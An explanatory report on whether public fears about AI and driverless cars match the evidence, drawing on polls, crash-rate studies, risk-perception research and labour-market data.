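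Survey respondents also tend to favour the middle answer in some countries, while in others they choose the extremes or agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. This partly explains South Korea's very low concern, because 61% of South Koreans chose "equally concerned and excited", the highest share anywhere. Excluding people who chose the middle or gave no answer, 42% of South Koreans were on the concerned side, the same as in Israel. The American figure was 83%, level with Canada and Brazil. Response habits may therefore change the order among the least worried countries, but they don't explain why Americans are among the most concerned.

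Translation adds another source of error. "Concerned" and "excited" aren't equally strong in every language, and "artificial intelligence" may make people think of a chatbot in one country and a robot in another. Gallup's 2021 definition of AI, machines that can "think and make decisions on their own", would have sounded stranger to someone who had never used the internet. Only about half of Indians and Kenyans had heard anything about AI when Pew asked in 2025, so many of their answers must be first impressions.

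Comparisons within one country avoid most of these difficulties because the same people use the same scale. In Nigeria, 46% trusted their own country to regulate AI, while 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China. A tendency among Nigerians to give high ratings would have raised all three figures, so it probably does not explain the gap. In Japan, 41% trusted their own country and 7% trusted China. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

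## Has fear of driverless cars followed their safety record?

Fear of driverless cars has followed their safety record only loosely. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless car, while 7% thought the driverless car was safer. Crash data for Waymo, the Google sister company known for its driverless taxis, suggest that the driverless car is safer. Driverless cars are among the best tests of whether trust in automation matches its reliability, because pollsters have asked about them for ten years and the companies' crashes are on public record.

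### The AAA series

Since 2016 AAA has asked American drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure. The last column gives the share who are afraid among those who chose trust or fear.

| Survey | Afraid | Trust | Unsure | Afraid, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | 20% | – | 79% |
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
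| December 2017 | 63% | – | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| January 2019 | 71% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
| January 2021 | 54% | 14% | 32% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30% | 79% |
| January 2023 | 68% | 9% | 23% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

The 2016 figures come from Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The figures from 2020 on come from reports on AAA's releases: AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, AlbanyCEO's *AAA* (2021), CarPro, CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) and My Central Oregon's *AAA*. The 60% for 2020 and the unsure shares for 2022 and 2023 equal 100% minus the shares for the other two answers.

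Reports differ on what share of American drivers feared riding in self-driving cars in 2017. AAA's March release (2017) opened with "three-quarters" and gave 78% further down, and news outlets used one or the other. The exact figure must be 78%, because *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2017) adds that 19% would trust the car and 4% were unsure. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) described the 78% as unchanged from 75% in 2016, a difference within the margin of error. The much lower figure of 63% comes from a separate survey in December 2017, which AAA announced a month later in *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018).

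That December survey was an outlier, since the four others from 2016 to 2019 put fear between 71% and 78%. AAA took the 15-point fall as a sign that drivers were becoming more comfortable with driverless cars. Then, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear was back up to 73% a few weeks later.

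Both changes are larger than the difference of about 6 points that chance could produce between two samples of 1,000. But if something about the December survey lowered its figure, part of the rise after Tempe was a return to normal. The share of millennials who were afraid went from 73% to 49% and then to 64% in little more than a year, so either their opinions changed easily or the December sample was unusual.

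Puma (2023), in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*, warns that AAA's survey results from before 2021 aren't comparable with later ones. AAA telephoned 1,008 adults in January 2019 (AAA, 2019). By 2021 it was using a randomly recruited panel, according to The Georgia Sun's *Do You Trust Self-Driving Cars?* (2021), and by 2023 most panel members answered online.

Among people who took a side, 78% were afraid in April 2018 and 79% in January 2021. The apparent 19-point drop in fear over that period came from more people saying they were unsure. Their share rose from 7% in 2018 to 28% in 2020 and 32% in 2021, which may be another effect of moving the survey from telephone to screen. The jump to 28% came a year before the break that AAA acknowledges, so the answer options may have changed earlier.

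The 13-point rise between 2022 and January 2023 is more reliable, because AAA's method stayed the same. Greg Brannon, who directs AAA's automotive research, pointed to well-publicised crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. Tesla's recall of nearly 363,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" system, which WTOP's *AAA* (2023) mentions alongside the rise, can't have caused it, because AAA finished interviewing on 17 January and the recall came in February. ChatGPT is also an unlikely cause, because Pew found in mid-December 2022 that concern about AI had barely changed in a year. Drivers therefore seem to have become more afraid of driverless cars before Americans became warier of AI in general.

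### Views of safety since 2018

Other surveys also show that confidence fell during the period when driverless cars drove most of their miles. Gallup asked in 2018 and October 2025 which mix of cars would make American roads safest. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that the share choosing all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%, while the share choosing all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%. Over the same period, the share expecting driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

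The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses a yearly survey to track the views of licensed drivers who knew at least something about the technology. These drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and fully automated private cars but more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. Their trust also grew in "Level 2" systems, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A general dislike of machines in control would not explain this pattern. Malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation.

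The most recent figures suggest a modest turn. YouGov asked many of the same questions twice, eight months apart, and published the earlier answers in *Driverless Cars* (2025).

| Share of Americans who | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| think an average person's car is safer to ride in than a driverless one | 70% | 65% |
| think the driverless car is safer | 7% | 7% |
| expect widespread driverless cars to increase road deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
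| expect them to decrease deaths and injuries | 16% | 21% |
| support allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town | 24% | 31% |
| oppose allowing them | 58% | 51% |

The changes on deaths and on local taxis exceed the margin of error, but YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and two polls are too few to establish a trend. During those months, the share who said driverless taxis already operated in their town rose from 12% to 19%. Party seems to matter little. In May, 31% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were very worried about driverless cars, a difference that could be due to chance.

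People outside the United States are also wary. In YouGov's eight-country study of driverless transport, Britons were the wariest, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Europeans' comfort with them was already low between 2014 and 2017.

### Crashes per million miles

Researchers compare robotaxis with human drivers by dividing each side's crashes by the miles it drove. Kusano and colleagues, a team at Waymo, did this in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2024. They used 7.1 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about four crashes in all. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 2.80. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced

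2.80 × 7.1 = 19.9 crashes

Four is about a fifth of 19.9, so the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

Four crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing those limits by 19.9 gives a reduction of between 49% and 95%, and even 49% would be a large improvement. In 2025 the same team repeated the comparison with 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians.

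The human benchmark is the less reliable half of the calculation, because police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. Researchers therefore raise the human figure, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be 2.80 × 0.68 = 1.9, the expected number of crashes would be 13.5, and Waymo's advantage would still be 70%, down from 80%.

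The average human driver includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. But the count also includes crashes in which somebody else ran into a stationary Waymo. Waymo's own staff wrote both studies, which is a reason for caution, although a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re reached a similar result from insurance claims. It found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage over 25.3 million miles.

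Deaths are too rare for a comparison of death rates to show quickly whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. If the cars cover a given distance with no deaths, their highest plausible death rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by that distance. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 3 / 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles.

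Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The studies cover only one company's cars, in a few cities with mild weather. People asked about "a driverless car" in a poll may be thinking of another make, or of a car that isn't driverless at all.

### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

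The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a safety driver, but federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but had failed to predict her path. Driverless test cars had by then covered only a small part of the roughly 85 million miles that Americans drive for each road death, so nobody could have shown from the data that they were safer than human drivers. Drivers who became more afraid that spring had judged the evidence reasonably well.

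The next famous case had no such effect on opinion. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. AAA found 68% of drivers afraid in its survey before the accident and 66% in the one after. Korosec reported AAA's view in 2018 that trust would rise and fall with high-profile accidents, but in AAA's surveys it fell after only one of the two best-known ones. Perhaps most people likely to be frightened by such an accident were already afraid by 2023.

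Driver-assistance systems have a more troubling record than Waymo's, yet drivers have come to trust them more. In June 2022 the federal road safety agency published 392 reports of crashes over about ten months involving cars with these systems switched on, 273 of them Teslas. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these counts because the carmakers did not report how many miles the systems had driven. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Simpler features such as automatic emergency braking do prevent them.

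Many drivers misunderstand what driver-assistance systems can do. Puma reported in 2023 that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. Nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. In Lee and See's terms, this is overtrust, which can lead to misuse.

Refusing to ride with Waymo is closer to disuse. In Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), which named Waymo as an example, 56% of respondents said they were unlikely to try such a service. If crashes involving cars with driver assistance caused the 2023 rise in fear, as Brannon suggested, drivers were judging driverless cars by the failures of a different technology.

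### Do drivers overrate themselves?

Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that most people think they drive better than average, and that this illusion is slowing a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. In AAA's December 2017 survey, 73% of drivers did rate themselves better than average, and Brannon thought this might explain why they hesitated to hand over control.

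People's overconfidence in their own driving explains rather little of the distrust, though. In May 2026, YouGov asked people to compare a driverless car with their own driving and with an average person's. Respondents favored their own driving by 72% to 8% and the average person's by 65% to 7%. If people distrusted driverless cars mainly because they overrated themselves, the second margin should have been much narrower.

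Men also fit the theory poorly. In the AAA survey, eight in ten men thought they were better-than-average drivers, a higher share than among drivers as a whole. Yet men were less likely than women to be afraid of riding in a self-driving car (52% compared with 73%).

Most people don't seem to believe that the cars are safer. In the May poll, 38% thought driverless cars had become safer over the past five years, 22% thought they had become less safe, and 22% weren't sure. Crash comparisons in specialist journals have probably reached few people.

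### Do people trust the cars because they have ridden in them?

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, though estimates vary with the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the share at 5% and Gallup at 10%, while *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports 7% from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", so someone who took a single ride on holiday might answer no, while Gallup asked whether people had ever ridden in one. Some people may also count a ride in a friend's Tesla as driverless.

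Many people who live where driverless rides are available don't use them. Waymo was offering rides in 11 cities when Gallup's results came out, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else*. In Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's markets, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, and most were sceptical of its safety (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)).

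People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of non-riders. Bishop counted only people who were "extremely" or "very" comfortable and found a gap of 35 percentage points.

Part of that gap must have existed before anyone took a ride, because the groups most likely to have ridden (younger adults, men and people with higher incomes) are also the most comfortable with the idea. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8% have ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The figures are 10.2% for men and 4.1% for women, and the rate in the richest households is nearly four times that in the poorest.

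Even if riding caused the whole difference, it could not have changed national opinion much so far. With 7% of adults having ridden and a gap of 51 points, riding would have added at most

0.07 × 51 = 3.6 points

to the national share who are comfortable, which is 25%. If a fifth of adults had ridden, the most it could add would be about 10 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because the people who ride next will be less keen than those who rode first.

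Comparing drivers with and without driver assistance is slightly cleaner, because people often get these features in a car they bought for other reasons. In AAA's 2016 survey, 84% of drivers whose cars had lane-keeping systems trusted the technology, compared with 50% of those without it. For automatic emergency braking, the figures were 71% and 44%. AAA concluded that gradual experience with such features could ease the fear of full automation.

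Drivers trust driver assistance more as it spreads, but the AAA Foundation's figures show no sign of this trust carrying over to robotaxis. A better test of whether riding in a robotaxi builds trust would be to give out free rides by lottery and compare the trust of winners and losers.

Riding in a driverless car doesn't seem to make people want fewer rules. Three quarters of adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and as many wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want each of these as people who hadn't.

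### What fear did to the rules

In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. People can like the cars and still want stricter rules. In Texas, Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, found that people favoured self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Officials have tightened the rules several times, but usually after a particular crash or under pressure from an organised group, and seldom in line with the polls.

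The federal government came closest to a national law on driverless cars when fear of them was highest. In March 2017, AAA reported that 78% of drivers were afraid of the cars. Six months later, the House of Representatives passed a bill without opposition that would have let companies put many more of them on the road and stopped states from setting their own performance standards. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had successfully lobbied to exclude heavy trucks from the bill.

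The Senate version stalled in 2018. Several Democratic senators had already objected to its safety provisions before Herzberg's death, and the crash strengthened their case. The bill's failure left much of the decision about driverless cars to the states, some of which were far more welcoming than Congress might have been.

Arizona was one of them. Its governor had invited Uber to test there with few conditions, and he suspended the company's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. Uber had already stopped its cars in all four cities where it was testing. But the suspension applied only to Uber, and Waymo opened a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs that December, when about seven in ten American drivers were still afraid to ride in a driverless car.

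California's regulators also punished a company without restricting driverless cars in general. A company there needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo sell rides around the clock throughout San Francisco, although city officials objected that the cars were blocking fire engines.

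Two months later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits. The regulators were judging whether they could trust a particular company, which polls about "driverless cars" don't measure.

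Proposals to require a human on board have come mostly from unions and their allies in legislatures. In 2023 California's legislature voted by a wide margin to require a trained human operator in driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters campaigned for the bill to protect both safety and jobs, while technology companies and business groups warned that it would drive the industry out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate the trucks, and he vetoed a similar bill the next year. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle, again with the Teamsters' support.

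The unions' position is popular. In a survey described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 84% opposed removing the driver or safety operator from robotaxis. The article is a second-hand account, and the survey also asked about Tesla's misleading product names, which may have influenced the answers.

Many people also share the unions' concern about jobs. When YouGov asked about the drawbacks of driverless taxis, 59% of respondents chose job losses for human drivers, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. A University of California San Diego study found that making people more aware of the technology does not by itself resolve their worries about jobs (KPBS, 2026). Better crash data wouldn't resolve them either, since a driverless truck that never crashed would still replace a human driver.

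Differences in fear are a poor explanation for why some places are stricter than others. New York's traffic law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, and when New York City gave Waymo a testing permit in August 2025, the company had to keep a specialist in the driver's seat. A month later, YouGov found that people in the Northeast were the least likely in the country to be very worried about driverless cars, at 30%. By May 2026 they were the most likely, at 44%. Each figure comes from fewer than 200 people, so the swing may be largely noise, but New York's hands-on-wheel rule is much older than either poll. Strong unions and a dense taxi trade are likelier explanations for the caution of the big north-eastern cities.

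The main dispute in Texas has been over which level of government should regulate driverless cars. The state barred its cities from doing so in 2017, which left Austin with little power over the robotaxis that later arrived there. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before running commercial vehicles without a driver, and lets the state withdraw it if the vehicles endanger the public. Cities still have no say, although three quarters of Americans told Batur and Pendyala that they wanted their communities to have one.

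## Do public worries about AI match the risks?

Public worries about AI match the evidence on some subjects and go beyond it on others. Experts share the public's fear of misuse and false information. Fear of job losses fits the experience of young workers in some occupations, but not yet that of the workforce as a whole. Experts disagree too widely about the risk to human survival to settle whether the public is right.

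### What "actual risk" can mean

Researchers can compare public opinion of driverless cars with the cars' crash rate per mile, but few of the harms people expect from AI have such a record. Companies and police have begun to count some of them, such as break-ins by hackers who used AI. Job losses are harder to count, because economists must first estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI. A catastrophe that has never happened can't be counted, so the public's view of that risk can only be compared with the judgment of people who have studied it.

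Whether a worry can be checked against the evidence also depends on the poll's wording. Statistics can't show that people are mistaken to feel "more concerned than excited" about AI. But those who told Pew in June 2026 that AI would mean fewer jobs in 20 years made a forecast, which can be checked in 2046.

### Dread and death counts

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people fear some hazards far more than the number of deaths would justify. For *Rating the Risks* (1979) they asked four groups of people to score the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming and nuclear power. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. Three of the groups were lay people (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a social club) and the fourth were experts.

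For 25 of the hazards, the researchers also found estimates of deaths per year. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay people's scores followed the estimates only moderately. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards. The experts thought it was much safer, and worried more than lay people did about surgery, swimming and X-rays.

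The researchers then had everyone rate the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether they dread it. Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to kill, together with people's own guesses at the death toll, predicted the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst on every undesirable quality, and people saw it as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic.

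Statistical analysis reduced the nine qualities to two, which Slovic later called dread and the unknown. In *Perception of risk* (1987) he reported that dread mattered more, and that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

AI is probably unfamiliar to many people, and most don't feel they chose it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2024, 59% of American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 14% said they had a great deal or quite a bit.

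### Is dread a mistake?

Some of the fear of nuclear power rested on a belief about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out to be a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official safety study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year. The expected toll from such an accident was therefore

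3,300 / 2,000,000 = 0.0017 deaths a year

Even if the accident killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be only 0.05 deaths a year, so the public's exaggerated idea of the accident can't explain the fear by itself. People must have disbelieved the odds or cared about something the expected toll leaves out.

Slovic argued in 1987 that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns missing from death counts. People may reasonably object more to a danger that someone else imposed on them than to one they chose. A town that loses 1,000 people in a day is also worse off than a country that loses 1,000 people on its roads over a year.

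This defence can excuse plain ignorance. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public put chemical waste and water pollution first and ranked indoor air pollution much lower. It's hard to think of a value that would make radon in one's own basement acceptable, and many people had probably never heard of the gas.

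Slovic's work suggests checking separately whether people have the facts about AI wrong and whether they would still object if they had the facts right. Pollsters rarely ask about the second.

### Where the public and the experts differ

In 2024, McClain and colleagues at Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences.

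| Share who | Public, 12–18 August 2024 | Experts, 14 August–31 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| expect it to be good for the economy | 21% | 69% |
| expect it to be good for medical care | 44% | 84% |
| expect it to be good for elections | 9% | 11% |
| expect it to be good for the news people get | 10% | 18% |
| expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
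| are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| think major harm to humans is extremely or very likely | 35% | 20% |

The gap in optimism between experts and the public is 50 points on how people do their jobs but almost disappears on elections and false information. Experts are optimistic about AI as a tool for work and medicine, but about as pessimistic as everyone else about its effect on public debate.

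Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. For lawyers, the figures were 38% and 23%.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied Slovic's method to AI in more detail. In the study, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts read short scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs". They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, average risk was 34.7 for the public and 19.3 for the experts, and average benefit was −5.2 for the public and 15.3 for the experts. Average overall value was −19.7 for the public and −4.0 for the experts,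 so even the experts were slightly negative about the scenarios.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much each group's overall judgment depended on risk and on benefit:

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

For the experts, benefit counted about three times as much as risk, and for the public about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues stress this difference in weighting, but it doesn't explain why the public was more negative. The experts' average ratings, put into the public's equation, give

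−3.6 − 0.361 × 19.3 + 0.703 × 15.3 = 0.2

The whole 16-point gap between the public's and the experts' ratings of these futures comes from their different views of how risky and how useful AI will be. If the public had seen the same risks and benefits as the experts but weighed them in its own way, it would have rated the futures slightly higher than the experts did.

I would be cautious about treating the difference between public and expert risk ratings as a dispute about facts, because a rating of "risk" can also reflect dread. Among the public, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. Many lay people may have started from a general liking or dislike of AI and answered both questions to match.

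### Are experts a fair standard?

People who think AI is harmful are less likely to become AI experts. In total, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to be good for the United States over 20 years, compared with 55% of those at universities and 17% of the public. Working for a company therefore explains little of the gap between experts and the public, but both groups of experts chose to work in AI, and the comparison can't remove the effect of that choice.

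Most of the experts were also men, and men were far more positive than women: 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female ones. For these to average out at the overall 56%, about three quarters of the sample must have been male. A sample with equal numbers would have given

0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 36 = 49.5%

This would still be nearly three times the public's figure. Female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

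A bigger problem is that people who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how firms will hire. Almost all of the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, and 61% of those users had found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. Some of the experts' optimism about work may simply reflect how well the tools suit their own jobs. They have the better record so far on driving, which is closer to an engineering question. About half (51%) thought AI would do better than people who drive for a living, compared with 19% of the public, and the robotaxi crash data mostly support the experts.

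Experts share the public's distrust of institutions, so it can't be dismissed as ignorance. McClain and colleagues found that 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, the figure was 60% at universities and 39% at private companies. Knowing more doesn't always make people less worried, either. Brauner and colleagues cite research by Lee and others, who found in 2024 that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

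### Job losses

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as Pew Research Center and Gallup both found in 2026. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but researchers can study whether job losses from AI have begun.

Job losses from AI haven't shown up in overall unemployment, which fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, Carbonaro reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Economists told Carbonaro that an ageing workforce and lower immigration have reduced the number of people looking for work, so a low unemployment rate is weaker evidence of a healthy job market than it used to be.

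*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year and considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

The most detailed evidence for slower hiring comes from payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the shortfall:

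1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap for older workers in the same occupations, and total employment at the firms rose about 6%. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, particularly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker rather than to help one.

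Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts but don't claim that AI caused them. Part of the divergence began around the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they control for how much education an occupation requires. Their sample also overrepresents AI-exposed occupations. But the gap remained when they checked whether interest rates, remote work or the technology sector could explain it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other possible causes, including overhiring in the pandemic, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

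Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found a similar pattern in unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young people, because people in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, not because they are losing jobs any faster.

Other researchers found no clear effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, when they thought an effect on new graduates should be easiest to detect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially looking added almost two points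 to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Yale's Budget Lab also saw no clear sign of an effect on employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who fails to get work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant is missing from the programmers' payroll but isn't unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data would reflect this, and Fairlie and Wu's would not. Kaymak's unemployment figures are harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's. Economists at the Dallas Fed chose not to judge AI exposure by unemployed people's occupations. One difficulty with doing so is that someone's last job may not be the one they are now applying for.

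Norway has better data, with records of every employer and employee up to March 2025. Researchers there found no solid evidence that AI had displaced workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, as Norwegian SciTech News reported in *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). The American gap was already 15% by July 2025, so the earlier end of the Norwegian data probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Either Norwegian employers behave differently or something besides AI is contributing to the American gap.

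Even if AI caused the entire decline in employment among young, highly exposed American workers, the damage to the economy so far would be small. In January 2026 the Dallas Fed calculated that if the whole decline had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

Public worry fits this evidence in one respect: fear of job losses has grown fastest among people under 30, the age group whose hiring has suffered. But Gallup found that it also rose by nine points in a year, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59, and experienced workers have shown no comparable loss. Their fears may still prove right over the next ten years, but what has happened so far to workers like them doesn't explain those fears.

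People may also be wrong about how AI reduces employment. Most of the evidence points to jobs that firms never advertise, which don't make the news as layoffs do. The Next Web counted more than 96,000 layoffs in the technology sector by the middle of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the 6.9 million Americans unemployed in November. Some of the companies attributed the layoffs to their investment in AI, but that can mean they needed the money for computers, not that software had taken over the work.

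### Misuse and security

Public and expert opinion are closest on the misuse of AI by people. In McClain and colleagues' surveys, roughly two thirds of experts were highly concerned about AI being used to impersonate people, and six in ten about misuse of personal data. Slightly larger shares of the public were highly concerned about each. Brauner and colleagues found that German experts and lay people also gave similar ratings to criminal use of AI.

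Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The greater concern about human misuse is notable because the poll followed well-publicised warnings about rogue agents. It also fits what investigators can document best, since explaining how a criminal used a chatbot requires no new theory of machine behaviour.

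Some harms from AI have been documented. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The company said the model did most of the work and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

Cases like this show that the worry has a basis, but not how large the risk is. The federal count of crashes involving driver assistance had a similar gap, because it didn't include the miles driven. To calculate a rate of AI misuse, someone would need to know how many attacks took place in total and how many the attackers would have carried out anyway with older tools. Companies also report only the misuse they catch, so the count is too low. They decide what to publish, which could bias the count in either direction, because a company may want to hide an embarrassing failure or advertise its vigilance.

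The Next Web reports that 71% of Americans said in February 2026 that AI would make their personal data less secure. Most specialists would agree, but neither they nor the public can say precisely how much less secure it would be.

### Human survival

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

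The poll measures how concerned people are that AI will kill everyone, but not how likely they think it is. This matters more here than for any other worry, because someone who thinks the chance is 2% could sensibly answer "very concerned", and so could someone who thinks it's 90%.

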